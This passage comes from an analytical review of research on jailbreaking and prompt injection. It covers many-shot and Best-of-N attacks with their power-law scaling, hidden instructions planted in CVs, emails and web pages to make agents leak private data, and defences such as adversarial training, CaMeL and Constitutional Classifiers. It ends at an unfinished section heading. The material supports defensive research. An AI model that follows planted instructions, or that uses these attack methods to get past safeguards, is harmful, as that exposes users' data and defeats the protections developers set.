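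Unlearning is further training meant to make a finished model behave as if it had never seen certain data. It would take much less computation than retraining from scratch, but none of these extraction studies tested it, so they provide no evidence that it works. Llama 3.1 405B also seemed to have lost most of its memorised text until somebody fine-tuned it, so a fair test would fine-tune an unlearned model and check whether the passages return. Failing to extract a passage would be weak evidence that the model had forgotten it, because Cooper and colleagues found that a 50-token ending from a book can be detectably memorised even when the chance of generating it is as low as about 10⁻²⁷, too small for anyone to obtain it by repeated sampling.

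Output filters try to stop memorised text from reaching the user, but they don't remove it from the model. Google's filter for Gemini returns an empty answer when it detects a recitation, and it blocked some of the output in both book studies. Ahmed and colleagues still recovered three-quarters of the Harry Potter novel from Gemini after adjusting their settings and wording. Filters also depend on the developer running the service, and anyone can download Llama 3.1 70B and use it without a filter.

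## Long prompts and repeated attempts: attacks whose success follows a power law

Ahmed and colleagues needed thousands of tries to jailbreak GPT-4.1, so the low odds of any one try succeeding gave the model some protection. Low odds give less protection when an attacker's chances improve quickly with effort.

Researchers have measured how the chance of success changes with effort for two simple attacks, one that makes the prompt longer and one that sends it many times. In both, the negative logarithm of that chance falls roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in prompt length or number of attempts divides the negative logarithm by about the same factor.

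### Many-shot jailbreaking

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, without further training. For example, a model shown a list of English words with their French translations will usually translate the next word. Many-shot jailbreaking exploits this ability, known as in-context learning. The attacker writes a long fake conversation in which an assistant complies with many forbidden requests, then adds the real request at the end. The attack became practical during 2023, when the longest prompts that models accepted grew from about 4,000 tokens to a million or more.

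Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, tested the attack on models that are now obsolete. It never worked on Claude 2.0 with five examples but worked consistently with 256. On yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, about 128 examples were enough for the attack to work on every model they tested, including GPT-4. The examples did not have to match the request. Requests for deceptive content succeeded just as often when the examples came from every category except deception, but failed when they all came from one other category. An attacker therefore needs varied examples more than prior knowledge of the forbidden subject.

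The team also measured the probability that a model gave to particular harmful answers, which shows progress even while the model still refuses. With n examples in the prompt, the average followed

−E[log P(harmful answer)] = C·n^(−α) + K.

The left side is large when the harmful answer is very unlikely and zero when it is certain. C sets the starting level, and α sets how fast the value falls as the attacker adds examples. K is a floor the value can't fall below, however many examples the attacker adds. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes, and α is its steepness.

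Performance on harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions, followed the same kind of curve, and larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had steeper slopes. If the attack and the harmless tasks rely on the same mechanism, a developer may find it hard to block the attack without also making the model worse at learning from legitimate examples.

### Starting level and slope

Anil and colleagues tracked the curve during ordinary safety tuning, both on example answers and by reinforcement learning. Tuning raised the starting level but did not reduce the slope. They then trained models on the attack itself, using prompts with up to ten examples followed by a harmless answer, and again only the starting level changed noticeably.

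Suppose K is 0, α is 0.5 and C is 12. With 144 examples, the formula gives 12/√144 = 1, so a typical harmful answer has a probability of e⁻¹, or 37%. If tuning triples C to 36, the formula gives 3 for the same prompt, and the probability drops to 5%. The attacker can get back to 37% by using 1,296 examples, nine times as many. If tuning instead halved α to 0.25 and left C at 12, the attacker would need 20,736 examples to reach 37%.

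A ninefold increase may be enough to stop the attack if the model can't accept prompts that long. But the limit on prompt length grew by much more than ninefold in a single year, and Anil and colleagues found that the attack needed fewer examples when combined with another jailbreak.

One way to understand the result is to treat each example as evidence about what kind of conversation the model is in. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026), which studies prompts that include pictures, writes the log-odds of harmful behaviour as

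L₀ + Σαᵢ − Σβⱼ.

L₀ is the model's leaning before it reads any examples. Each harmful example adds some αᵢ (separate from the slope above), and each harmless one subtracts some βⱼ. Safety tuning lowers L₀, towards refusal, but can leave the weight of each example unchanged. If all examples had equal weight, a plain sum would make the attack improve faster than a power law, so the paper adds a correction for redundant examples. This fits the finding that varied examples work better.

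Later work shows that tuning can also change the slope. Ackerman and Panickssery (*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, mixing ordinary conversations with many-shot attacks that were given proper responses. On three of their four test collections, lengthening the attack no longer made the harmful answer more likely. On the fourth it still did, and they estimated that jailbreaks would reappear when the prompt contained around 256 examples. The tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the original and could still learn from harmless examples in its prompt.

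Anil and colleagues trained on attacks with up to ten examples and, in the supervised version, tested on attacks with up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with up to 49 examples for harmful questions (65 for attacks that elicit insults) and tested on up to 48. They showed that tuning can flatten the curve over the range it covers, at least in one small model, but they did not show that the curve stays flat beyond that range. The unchanged slope that Anil and colleagues found is therefore evidence about the training they tried, and other kinds of tuning may do better.

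Changing the prompt worked best in the 2024 study. Anil and colleagues tested defenses against an attack with 205 examples that succeeded 61% of the time. Adding examples of refusals reduced this only to 54%, but adding warnings before and after the user's text reduced it to 2%. *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic's summary of the research, concludes that fine-tuning "merely delayed the jailbreak" and reports more success with classifying and modifying prompts before the model receives them. However, the 2% comes from a static attack, and the researchers left the effect of the warnings on ordinary use for later work.

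### Best-of-N jailbreaking

An attacker who can't send a very long prompt can send a short one repeatedly. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) took 159 harmful requests and randomly altered their spelling and capitalisation, keeping them readable. They sent up to 10,000 versions of each request, stopping when one produced a harmful answer. The table gives the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded.

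| Model | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64.1% | 85.1% | 94.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 65.8% | 84.8% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 74.4% | 88.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.2% | 62.7% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18.4% | 41.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.1% | 29.6% | 49.7% |

Sending each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet once, unaltered, worked for 0.6% of them. The researchers checked apparent successes by hand, but they counted answers that gave only part of the harmful information. They also switched off Gemini's optional safety filter, as an attacker could. They estimated that attacking GPT-4o cost about $9 for 100 attempts and $866 for 10,000. The attack also worked on 52% of requests against a Llama 3 model protected by Circuit Breakers.

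Writing ASR for the success rate after N attempts, Hughes and colleagues fitted

−log(ASR) = a·N^(−b).

For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the left side is 2.20 after 100 attempts and 1.22 after 1,000, so ten times as many attempts multiplied it by 0.555. Under the power law, the next tenfold increase should multiply it by 0.555 again, giving 0.68, which corresponds to a success rate of 51% after 10,000 attempts. The actual rate was 49.7%. When the researchers used the first 1,000 text attempts to forecast the success rate after 10,000, their average error was 4.4 percentage points, and they tended to underestimate the attack's success on the weaker models.

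They also sent each successful prompt again 100 times. On average, it worked 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. A new random version would work far less often, so the attacker had found a better input as well as getting lucky with the model's random choice of words. But someone who reran one of these prompts once would usually get a refusal and might wrongly conclude that the original report was false.

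### Why success rises so slowly

Suppose each attempt on a request has the same chance p of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of k attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt at a request independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found that individual requests in the Best-of-N data did follow this exponential pattern. The curve for the whole set is slower because p differs between requests. The easy requests succeed almost immediately, and further progress depends on a long tail of requests for which p is extremely small. Llama 3 8B had no such tail, because every request succeeded within the available attempts, and the attack success rate against it rose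 faster than a power law.

The shape of the tail affects forecasts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes that p varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of unbroken requests then falls in proportion to a fixed power of N. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, instead finds that the exponent grows slowly with N. If so, a power law fitted to a few hundred attempts will underestimate a persistent attacker's success, as Hughes and colleagues' forecasts did for the weaker models. Biroli's evidence comes from five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly from an attack that adds noise to the model's internal numbers.

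Tuning could affect the success rate in two ways. If it made every request ten times less likely to succeed per attempt, the attacker would need ten times as many attempts to get the same results. If it reduced p to zero for some requests, the success rate would level off below 100% however long the attacker continued. Hughes and colleagues found that the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flatten near the end, but they attribute this to successes they later reclassified as harmless, not to requests that can't succeed.

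### The arithmetic of rare failures

Even if a model fails on only 1 in 10,000 attempts, an attacker who makes 10,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9999^10,000).

| Chance per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

Making each attempt ten times less likely to succeed moves every figure in the table one column to the right. An attacker who stops at 10,000 attempts then has about a 10% chance of success instead of 63%, an improvement well worth having. But the attacker can restore the 63% chance by making 100,000 attempts.

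These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found that some of their own data broke this assumption. They had sent an identical prompt 100 times to a model set to choose its words with almost no randomness, so the 100 attempts were effectively one. They raised the randomness setting and reran the whole experiment.

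Their comparison of two defences shows that a per-attempt average can be misleading. SAGE, a published defence, tells the model to assess a request before answering it. On the open model Gemma-2-9B, SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts, while a separate classifier that screened requests stopped 95.6%. If every attempt had been independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker making 100 attempts per request would have succeeded at least once on about 18% of requests under SAGE and 99% under the classifier. The attacker actually succeeded on 12 of 100 requests under SAGE and 10 of 100 under the classifier.

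The likely reason is that this attack used one fixed prompt for each request. A classifier gives the same verdict on the same prompt every time, so its failures were concentrated on a few requests. SAGE's verdict comes from the model's own partly random output, so each repetition gives the attacker another chance at a favourable verdict. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend separating the screening from the answering. Repeated attempts can still get past a classifier if the attacker varies the prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, varying the prompt raised the number of requests on which the attack succeeded despite a classifier from 13 to 57.

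### Predicting failures before release

A developer who tests a model on 1,000 queries will probably not see a failure that occurs once in a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from small tests. For each query, they estimated the probability of a harmful output instead of recording only whether one appeared. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grew with the number of queries.

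Under the method, the negative logarithm of the highest failure probability among the queries falls as a power law in the number of queries. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries has a failure probability of e⁻²⁰, about 1 in 500 million, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has e⁻¹⁰, about 1 in 22,000. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast is e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, for 10,000 queries and e⁻²·⁵, or 8%, for 100,000. The developer would probably have seen no failures among the first 1,000 queries.

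Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten highest scores in each test set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is good for such a long extrapolation, but a tenfold error can still be the difference between a 63% and a 10% chance of failure. Across all their tests of the worst query, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

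They also forecast the total risk when a model answers n different queries once each:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The overall risk from many queries can be high even when no single query is dangerous. Most of the misuse tests used the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate. A smaller test that repeatedly sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku also gave fairly accurate forecasts.

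The method assumes that queries after release resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not model attackers who adjust their queries to the model's responses, and their largest forecasts covered fewer than a million queries, while commercial models receive billions a day. A good forecast of this kind is therefore much more useful for predicting accidents and unsophisticated misuse than for predicting what a determined attacker could do.

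### Newer models, rate limits and bans

There seem to be no published tests of many-shot jailbreaking or Best-of-N on the leading models of 2026. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) compared many-shot jailbreaking with its own attack, which surrounds a harmful request with long, harmless text. On a Mistral model, many-shot jailbreaking succeeded 12.5% of the time and the new attack 54.5%, but many-shot jailbreaking was highly effective on Gemini Flash. According to the paper, many-shot prompts are also easier for a filter to detect because their examples are openly harmful.

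*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study by the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, offers the closest evidence on current models. It put 7,826 harmful requests through six fixed disguises, including one with a few examples of compliance, and counted an attempt as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. The disguises worked in 0.17% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. An adaptive search, in which another model kept revising the prompt, succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 5.0% of requests to Fable 5. Most of its successes came within one or two rounds of revision, and further rounds added little.

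Fixed disguises work much less well than random misspellings did in 2024, but we can't infer from these results what 10,000 attempts per request would achieve. If every attempt on Fable 5 had the same independent 0.04% chance of success, at least one of 10,000 attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. But if the 17 successes behind that figure came from a few unusually easy requests, attempts on most of the others might never succeed. *AI Security Leaderboard* searched more systematically for a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and found none, so it could put only a lower limit on the cost of finding one.

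A company that runs its own model can also limit the number of attempts. A limit of one per minute would stretch 10,000 attempts over a week and 100,000 over ten weeks, but it wouldn't change the odds of any attempt. Closing accounts has a larger effect. Suppose each attempt has a chance p of success and a separate, small chance q of getting the account closed. The chance that an account succeeds before it is lost is then about

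p / (p + q).

If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding and a 1 in 100 chance of getting the account banned, an account has about a 1% chance of succeeding before it is banned, so the attacker would need roughly 100 accounts. If tuning makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed, the attacker needs roughly 1,000. Opening 1,000 accounts unnoticed is probably much harder than sending 100,000 messages from one, so tuning helps more when the company also bans attackers. This depends on recognising attacks reliably, since a high ban rate can also mean closing the accounts of people whose requests are odd but innocent.

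Attackers can respond by raising p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Hughes and colleagues put a prefix of 100 many-shot examples in front of their Best-of-N requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prefix alone worked on only 6.3% of requests, but it reduced the number of attempts needed for a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274. A limit of 1,000 attempts would therefore have done little against the combined attack, although it would have held back Best-of-N without the prefix.

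## Prompt injection against AI agents

A company can close the account of someone who keeps trying to jailbreak its chatbot. That doesn't help against someone who plants instructions in an email or on a web page, because the attack runs through the victim's account.

### Instructions and data in one stream

An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it search a mailbox, run code or fill in forms. It works in a loop. The model reads the user's request and writes a tool call, which is a line of text instructing ordinary software to, for example, fetch the latest emails. The software does this and adds the result to the text the model has read so far. The model then reads the whole text and writes either another tool call or an answer.

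*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives a harmless example. A recruiter's system instructs a model to score a CV against a job's requirements, then adds the CV. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model receives the recruiter's instruction, the work history and the hidden line as a single sequence of tokens. It may infer from the context that the line is only part of the CV, but nothing in its design guarantees that it will.

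The same mistake can expose private data that the model can access. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an injection extract data without the user doing anything.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a perfectly safe model could follow planted instructions, because they can be reasonable requests, such as forwarding an email. The model therefore has to judge who is asking as well as what they are asking for.

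### Why the fix for databases doesn't carry over

Databases had a similar problem. Programs give them commands in a language called SQL, and carelessly written websites used to build these commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed. A visitor could type SQL into a surname box and get the database to run it. According to David C, these attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites.

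The parameterised query ended most SQL injection attacks. The website sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately. The database then treats that text as data, such as a surname, whatever it contains.

David C argues that this fix can't be applied to a language model. A database uses different operations to run a command and store a surname, but a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can mark outside material as data or train the model to give it less authority, but either way the model separates data from instructions only as far as it has learned to. StruQ and Meta SecAlign used both methods, and adaptive attacks still broke both defenses.

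The article concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated the way SQL injection was. It calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. In computer security, a "confused deputy" is a program tricked into misusing its privileges by someone who has fewer.

This is a strong argument against expecting tuning to guarantee protection, but it is much weaker as a forecast of how often attacks will succeed. A model could in principle learn to tell instructions from information so well that attacks hardly ever work. Office workers also receive both through the same inbox, and most of them ignore most scams. Only experiments can show how close training can bring a model to that standard.

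### Google's adversarial fine-tuning of Gemini

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to resist prompt injection and published the results in May 2025. Google has since moved on to Gemini 4, but the work is unusually informative because the team attacked the model again after training it.

In their main tests, the attacker wanted the agent to send out a piece of private information, such as the user's passport number. The attacker knew neither the number nor the rest of the conversation, and so needed one planted text that would work in many different conversations. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker looks for the text x that solves

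maximise over x: E[ A(M(u, d, x), d) ].

Here u is the user's request, d is the private information, and M(u, d, x) is what the model writes after reading all three. A is 1 if that output contains a tool call that sends d to the attacker, and 0 otherwise. E is the average over users and their private data. A real attacker can't compute this average, but can develop the text on invented conversations and hope that it also works on real ones.

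The team automated the practice with three search methods. TAP and Actor Critic write the planted text in ordinary language, while Beam Search adds a string of random-looking tokens. Producing a highly successful text against Gemini 2.0 Flash without defences cost less than $10.

To make the training data, Shi and colleagues invented a wide range of conversations in which an agent uses tools, then ran the searches to produce thousands of planted texts that worked. They paired each attack with a response in which the model ignored the planted text and did what the user had asked. Gemini 2.5 was trained on these pairs and also with reinforcement learning against attacks. The training data included the agent's email tool but not its calendar tool, so that attacks through the calendar would show whether the training also helped with a tool it hadn't covered.

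The first test used 1,799 prompts containing static attacks that the team had developed against Gemini 2.0. The success rate fell from 92% to 18%, even though the prompts used tools that were not in the training data. When the team reran the searches against Gemini 2.5, the results were much more mixed. The table shows how often the planted text worked.

| Tool and search method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
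|---|---|---|
| Email (in training), TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar (not in training), TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average of the six rates fell from 89% to 42%. A good part of that drop comes from Beam Search, which almost stopped working. The average for the two methods that write ordinary language fell only from 91% to 62%, and TAP's success rate through the calendar barely changed.

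Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability offset some of the benefit of the training. They had been attacking successive versions of Gemini since early 2024 and found that a model that follows instructions better can also follow planted ones better. The table doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because the two models also differ in ability and in many other ways. And since the team used the same three search methods for training and testing, the results provide little evidence about other kinds of attack.

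Still, the team saw no noticeable drop in performance on other tasks after the training, and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other leading models on a public leaderboard when Google released it. This is evidence against the common view that adversarial training has to make a model worse.

A warning not to reveal private information, added after the outside material, was a much simpler measure and did more against the most successful attack. With the warning, TAP succeeded through the calendar 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0, which had none of the new training, and 6.2% of the time against Gemini 2.5. But the warning would also hinder a user who wants the agent to send a passport number to a travel agent, and Shi and colleagues think it probably works better against their simple one-step attacks than it would against more complicated ones.

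They also tested the warning and seven other added defences on Gemini 2.0 against each of the three searches. In 16 of the 24 combinations, attacks adapted to the defence did at least as well as attacks developed without it. In the other eight, the older attacks did better. The team explained this as Athalye and colleagues had explained failed image defences, saying that the defence made the search harder but did not remove the inputs the search was meant to find.

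### OpenAI's trained attacker

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model to attack its Atlas browser agent. Before settling on an attack, the attacking model can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model then revises the draft and tries again, several times if necessary. OpenAI doesn't show the agent's reasoning to outsiders, so it hopes its own attacker will find weaknesses before they do.

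According to OpenAI, most earlier automated attacks caused simple failures, such as making the agent produce a particular phrase or a single unwanted tool call. The trained attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports. One new class of attack prompted the December 2025 update, for which OpenAI retrained the agent and strengthened the safeguards around it.

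The post gives no success rates from before or after the update, so readers cannot tell how much the retraining achieved. OpenAI does not expect prompt injection to ever be fully solved, and says the nature of the problem makes deterministic security guarantees difficult. It advises people to keep the agent logged out of their accounts when possible, to check its confirmation requests carefully, and to give it narrow tasks instead of telling it to review their email and do whatever is needed. These precautions all limit the harm a successful injection can do.

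### When the training attacks are too alike

Training against an automated attacker works only as well as the variety of its attacks allows. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested this on Qwen3-4B, an open model far smaller than commercial models. They generated attacks with RL-Hammer, a method that trains a language model to write injections. They rewarded this model when the agent carried out the planted task and also finished the user's task, so that nothing seemed wrong.

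Once the attacking model found a wording that worked, the reward pushed it towards similar wordings, and its attacks became concentrated on two templates. He and colleagues trained Qwen on these attacks together with a set of fixed ones. Qwen got better at resisting the attacks it had seen, but the success rate of one family of attacks kept out of the training rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

He and colleagues describe this as a failure to improve robustness against unseen strategies, which seems too harsh. Across all the fixed attacks they had held out, the average success rate fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. The training did help, but unevenly, and at a considerable cost in ordinary usefulness:

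| Training | Tasks completed without an attack | Success of unseen fixed attacks | Success of an adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| Attack examples | 49.5% | 19.6% | 40.0% |
| Attack examples with reasoning | 54.6% | 4.2% | 27.5% |

The last row shows the first part of their remedy. Before each tool call, the model writes out whether the call follows from the user's request. An attacker can keep rewording an injection to make it look less like one, but can't change what the user asked for.

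The second part is a reward for variety. A language model describes the strategy behind each new attack in a few words, and software turns the description into a list of numbers, x. The software then tries to rebuild x from strategies it already knows, which form the columns of a table V, by solving

minimise over z: ½‖x − Vz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The numbers in z show how much each known strategy contributes. The first term measures how badly the rebuilt version fits, and the second, weighted by λ, keeps most of z at zero, so only a few strategies contribute. Another language model rates how well those few explain the new attack, and the attacker gets a larger bonus when the explanation is worse.

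To test whether the bonus helped, He and colleagues divided the attacker's training into phases and trained a fresh copy of the defended model on the attacks from each. They then tested every copy on a family of attacks it had not seen. Without the bonus, the success rate of these unseen attacks rose from 20% against the copy trained on the first phase to 25% against the copy trained on the last. With the bonus, it fell from 50% to 20%. This drop is large, but the run with the bonus started at a much higher rate and ended where the other run began, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the bonus helps.

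The full method, RETA, combines both parts with reinforcement learning that rewards the agent for completing the user's task and for rejecting the planted one. Six adaptive attacks succeeded on average 2.92% of the time against one small model and 3.75% against another, and no attack succeeded more than 10% of the time. Like the figures for SecOPD and SecPO, these come from the method's own developers.

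### Attack rates on commercial agents

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition to attack 22 commercial agents in 44 realistic scenarios. Entrants submitted 1.8 million attacks, some typed directly to the agent and others planted in material it read. More than 60,000 of them, about 3%, made an agent break its rules. When the organisers tried a selection of strong attacks from the competition on 19 models, nearly all of the agents broke most of the tested rules within 10 to 100 queries. Attacks often transferred from one model to another, and larger or more capable models were not reliably safer. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the competition.

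Since then, some developers have begun to publish their own success rates for injection attacks, which depend heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, the document that describes a model's tests. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked. When the model operated a computer through its screen without added safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

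If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, ten attempts would have reached 86%, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others.

By June 2026, Anthropic had a new system card for Claude Fable 5 and the closely related Mythos 5. Digital Applied (2026) quotes its attack success rate for adaptive injections against a coding agent, with 200 attempts per scenario, as 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The significance of the 0.41% depends on whether it is a share of scenarios or of attempts. If attackers succeeded in 0.41% of scenarios after 200 attempts at each, the agent resisted almost completely. But an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed about 56% of the time if 0.41% is the chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent.

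Progress from one model to the next has also been uneven. Anthropic says Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. But on Anthropic's own safety tests for coding and computer use, it scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

OpenAI's models resist attacks in the chat window much better than attacks that arrive by other routes. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes this pattern for GPT-5.6 in August. According to Cross, OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, which means it failed about once in 10,000 direct attacks and once in 35 indirect ones. The two sets of attacks may not have been equally hard, but an agent that reads web pages and email is exposed mainly to indirect attacks.

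PromptArmor, a company that sells protection against prompt injection, says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only known one whose attacks have succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. The benchmark is built around long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding failures, but if its claim is right, the model is unusually resistant to the attacks in existing tests and still vulnerable to those in a new kind of test.

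### Limiting what the agent may do

Developers who accept that a model will sometimes obey the wrong text can still limit what the agent does as a result. David C recommends putting more effort into ordinary software that restricts the agent's actions than into keeping malicious text away from the model. The article repeats a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. Under this rule, an agent that reads mail from strangers would have only the tools its owner would give a stranger.

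The rule is safe but restrictive, since most people want an agent that can both read their mail and act on it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich that is meant to allow both.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the time of Friday's dinner in her email and put it in her calendar. In CaMeL, one model receives only her request and writes a short program that searches her mail, extracts the time from the right message, and creates an event. A second model reads the message and extracts the time, but it has no tools. If the message also contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, the second model may try to follow it, but the attack fails because the program has no step that forwards mail.

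Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from. If the program is about to send a confidential document to an address that came from a stranger's email, the software can block the step or require the user's approval. Someone has to write the rules for this, and if they require approval too often, users will learn to click "yes" without reading.

On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for an agent without it. That is a loss of about one in twelve of the tasks the agent could otherwise have done, but its security doesn't depend on how persuasive the planted text is. Gemini 2.5's training reduced its usefulness little or not at all, but a well-chosen text could still defeat it 94.6% of the time.

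CaMeL's guarantee covers what the agent does, but not whether the information it uses is true. Whoever sent the message about Friday's dinner can still put the wrong time in it, and a planted sentence can still distort a summary. The design also suits some tasks poorly. If the user asks the agent to follow a list of instructions in a colleague's email, no program written before reading the email can contain the right steps. A reliable comparison needs tasks in which both security and usefulness depend on the outside material, so He and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of theirs. On such tasks, the loss of usefulness could be much greater than seven percentage points.

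## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: filters added to a tuned model

The ordinary software that CaMeL uses to protect an agent can check where an email address came from, but not whether an answer would help someone make nerve gas. To block such answers, Anthropic uses safeguard classifiers, which are separate trained models that check what users send to its Claude models and what Claude writes.

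Anthropic had already tuned Claude to refuse requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test of that tuning on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that is now obsolete. Of the 10,000 jailbreak prompts that researchers generated, 86% succeeded.

Anthropic was most worried about universal jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) define one as a technique that reliably gets detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a particular dangerous field. They reason that someone without training needs help with many steps and can't check the answers, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is of little use.

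### From written rules to a filter

The "constitution" is a plain-language list of the kinds of content the classifiers should allow and block. In Anthropic's example, recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. Listing what to allow helps keep the classifiers from blocking harmless chemistry.

A language model without safety tuning writes requests covering everything on the list and answers them. Software then translates and rewords these examples, and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers also have the model write new attacks from descriptions of known techniques. They add a large pool of harmless conversations, then fine-tune language models to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones.

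In the first version, an input classifier read the user's prompt, and an output classifier read Claude's answer as it appeared. After every token, the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system cut the answer off. Training minimised

λ·L_next + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ).

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and pₜ is the estimate after t tokens. BCE is a penalty that grows as pₜ moves away from y. L_next is the usual penalty for mispredicting the next token. The researchers included it with weight λ to discourage overfitting.

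### The first study

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that put robustness ahead of convenience. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). They submitted 113 reports, but none described a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions in even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, so it failed the requirement that a protected model stay useful.

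The researchers then replayed a random sample of the participants' prompts with different protections in place:

| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Safety tuning | About 14% |
| Safety tuning and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety tuning and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Tuning stopped only about one in eight of the attacks that worked on the untuned model. This understates its value, because the participants knew they were attacking a tuned model and had little reason to send the plain requests that tuning stops. They were trying to beat the classifiers too, though, and had much less success. (Even the untuned model's rate is low, probably because people had reworded the questions so heavily that the answers were no longer harmful.)

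A second version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of allowed content. It reduced the success rate of the machine-generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It needed 23.7% more computation than Claude alone and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, a difference that was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000. The increase in refusals was more noticeable for harmless chemistry questions. The machine-generated attacks were static, although some were designed to get past classifiers. The study's best evidence of robustness against people therefore comes from a different system than its low refusal rate.

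### The public challenge

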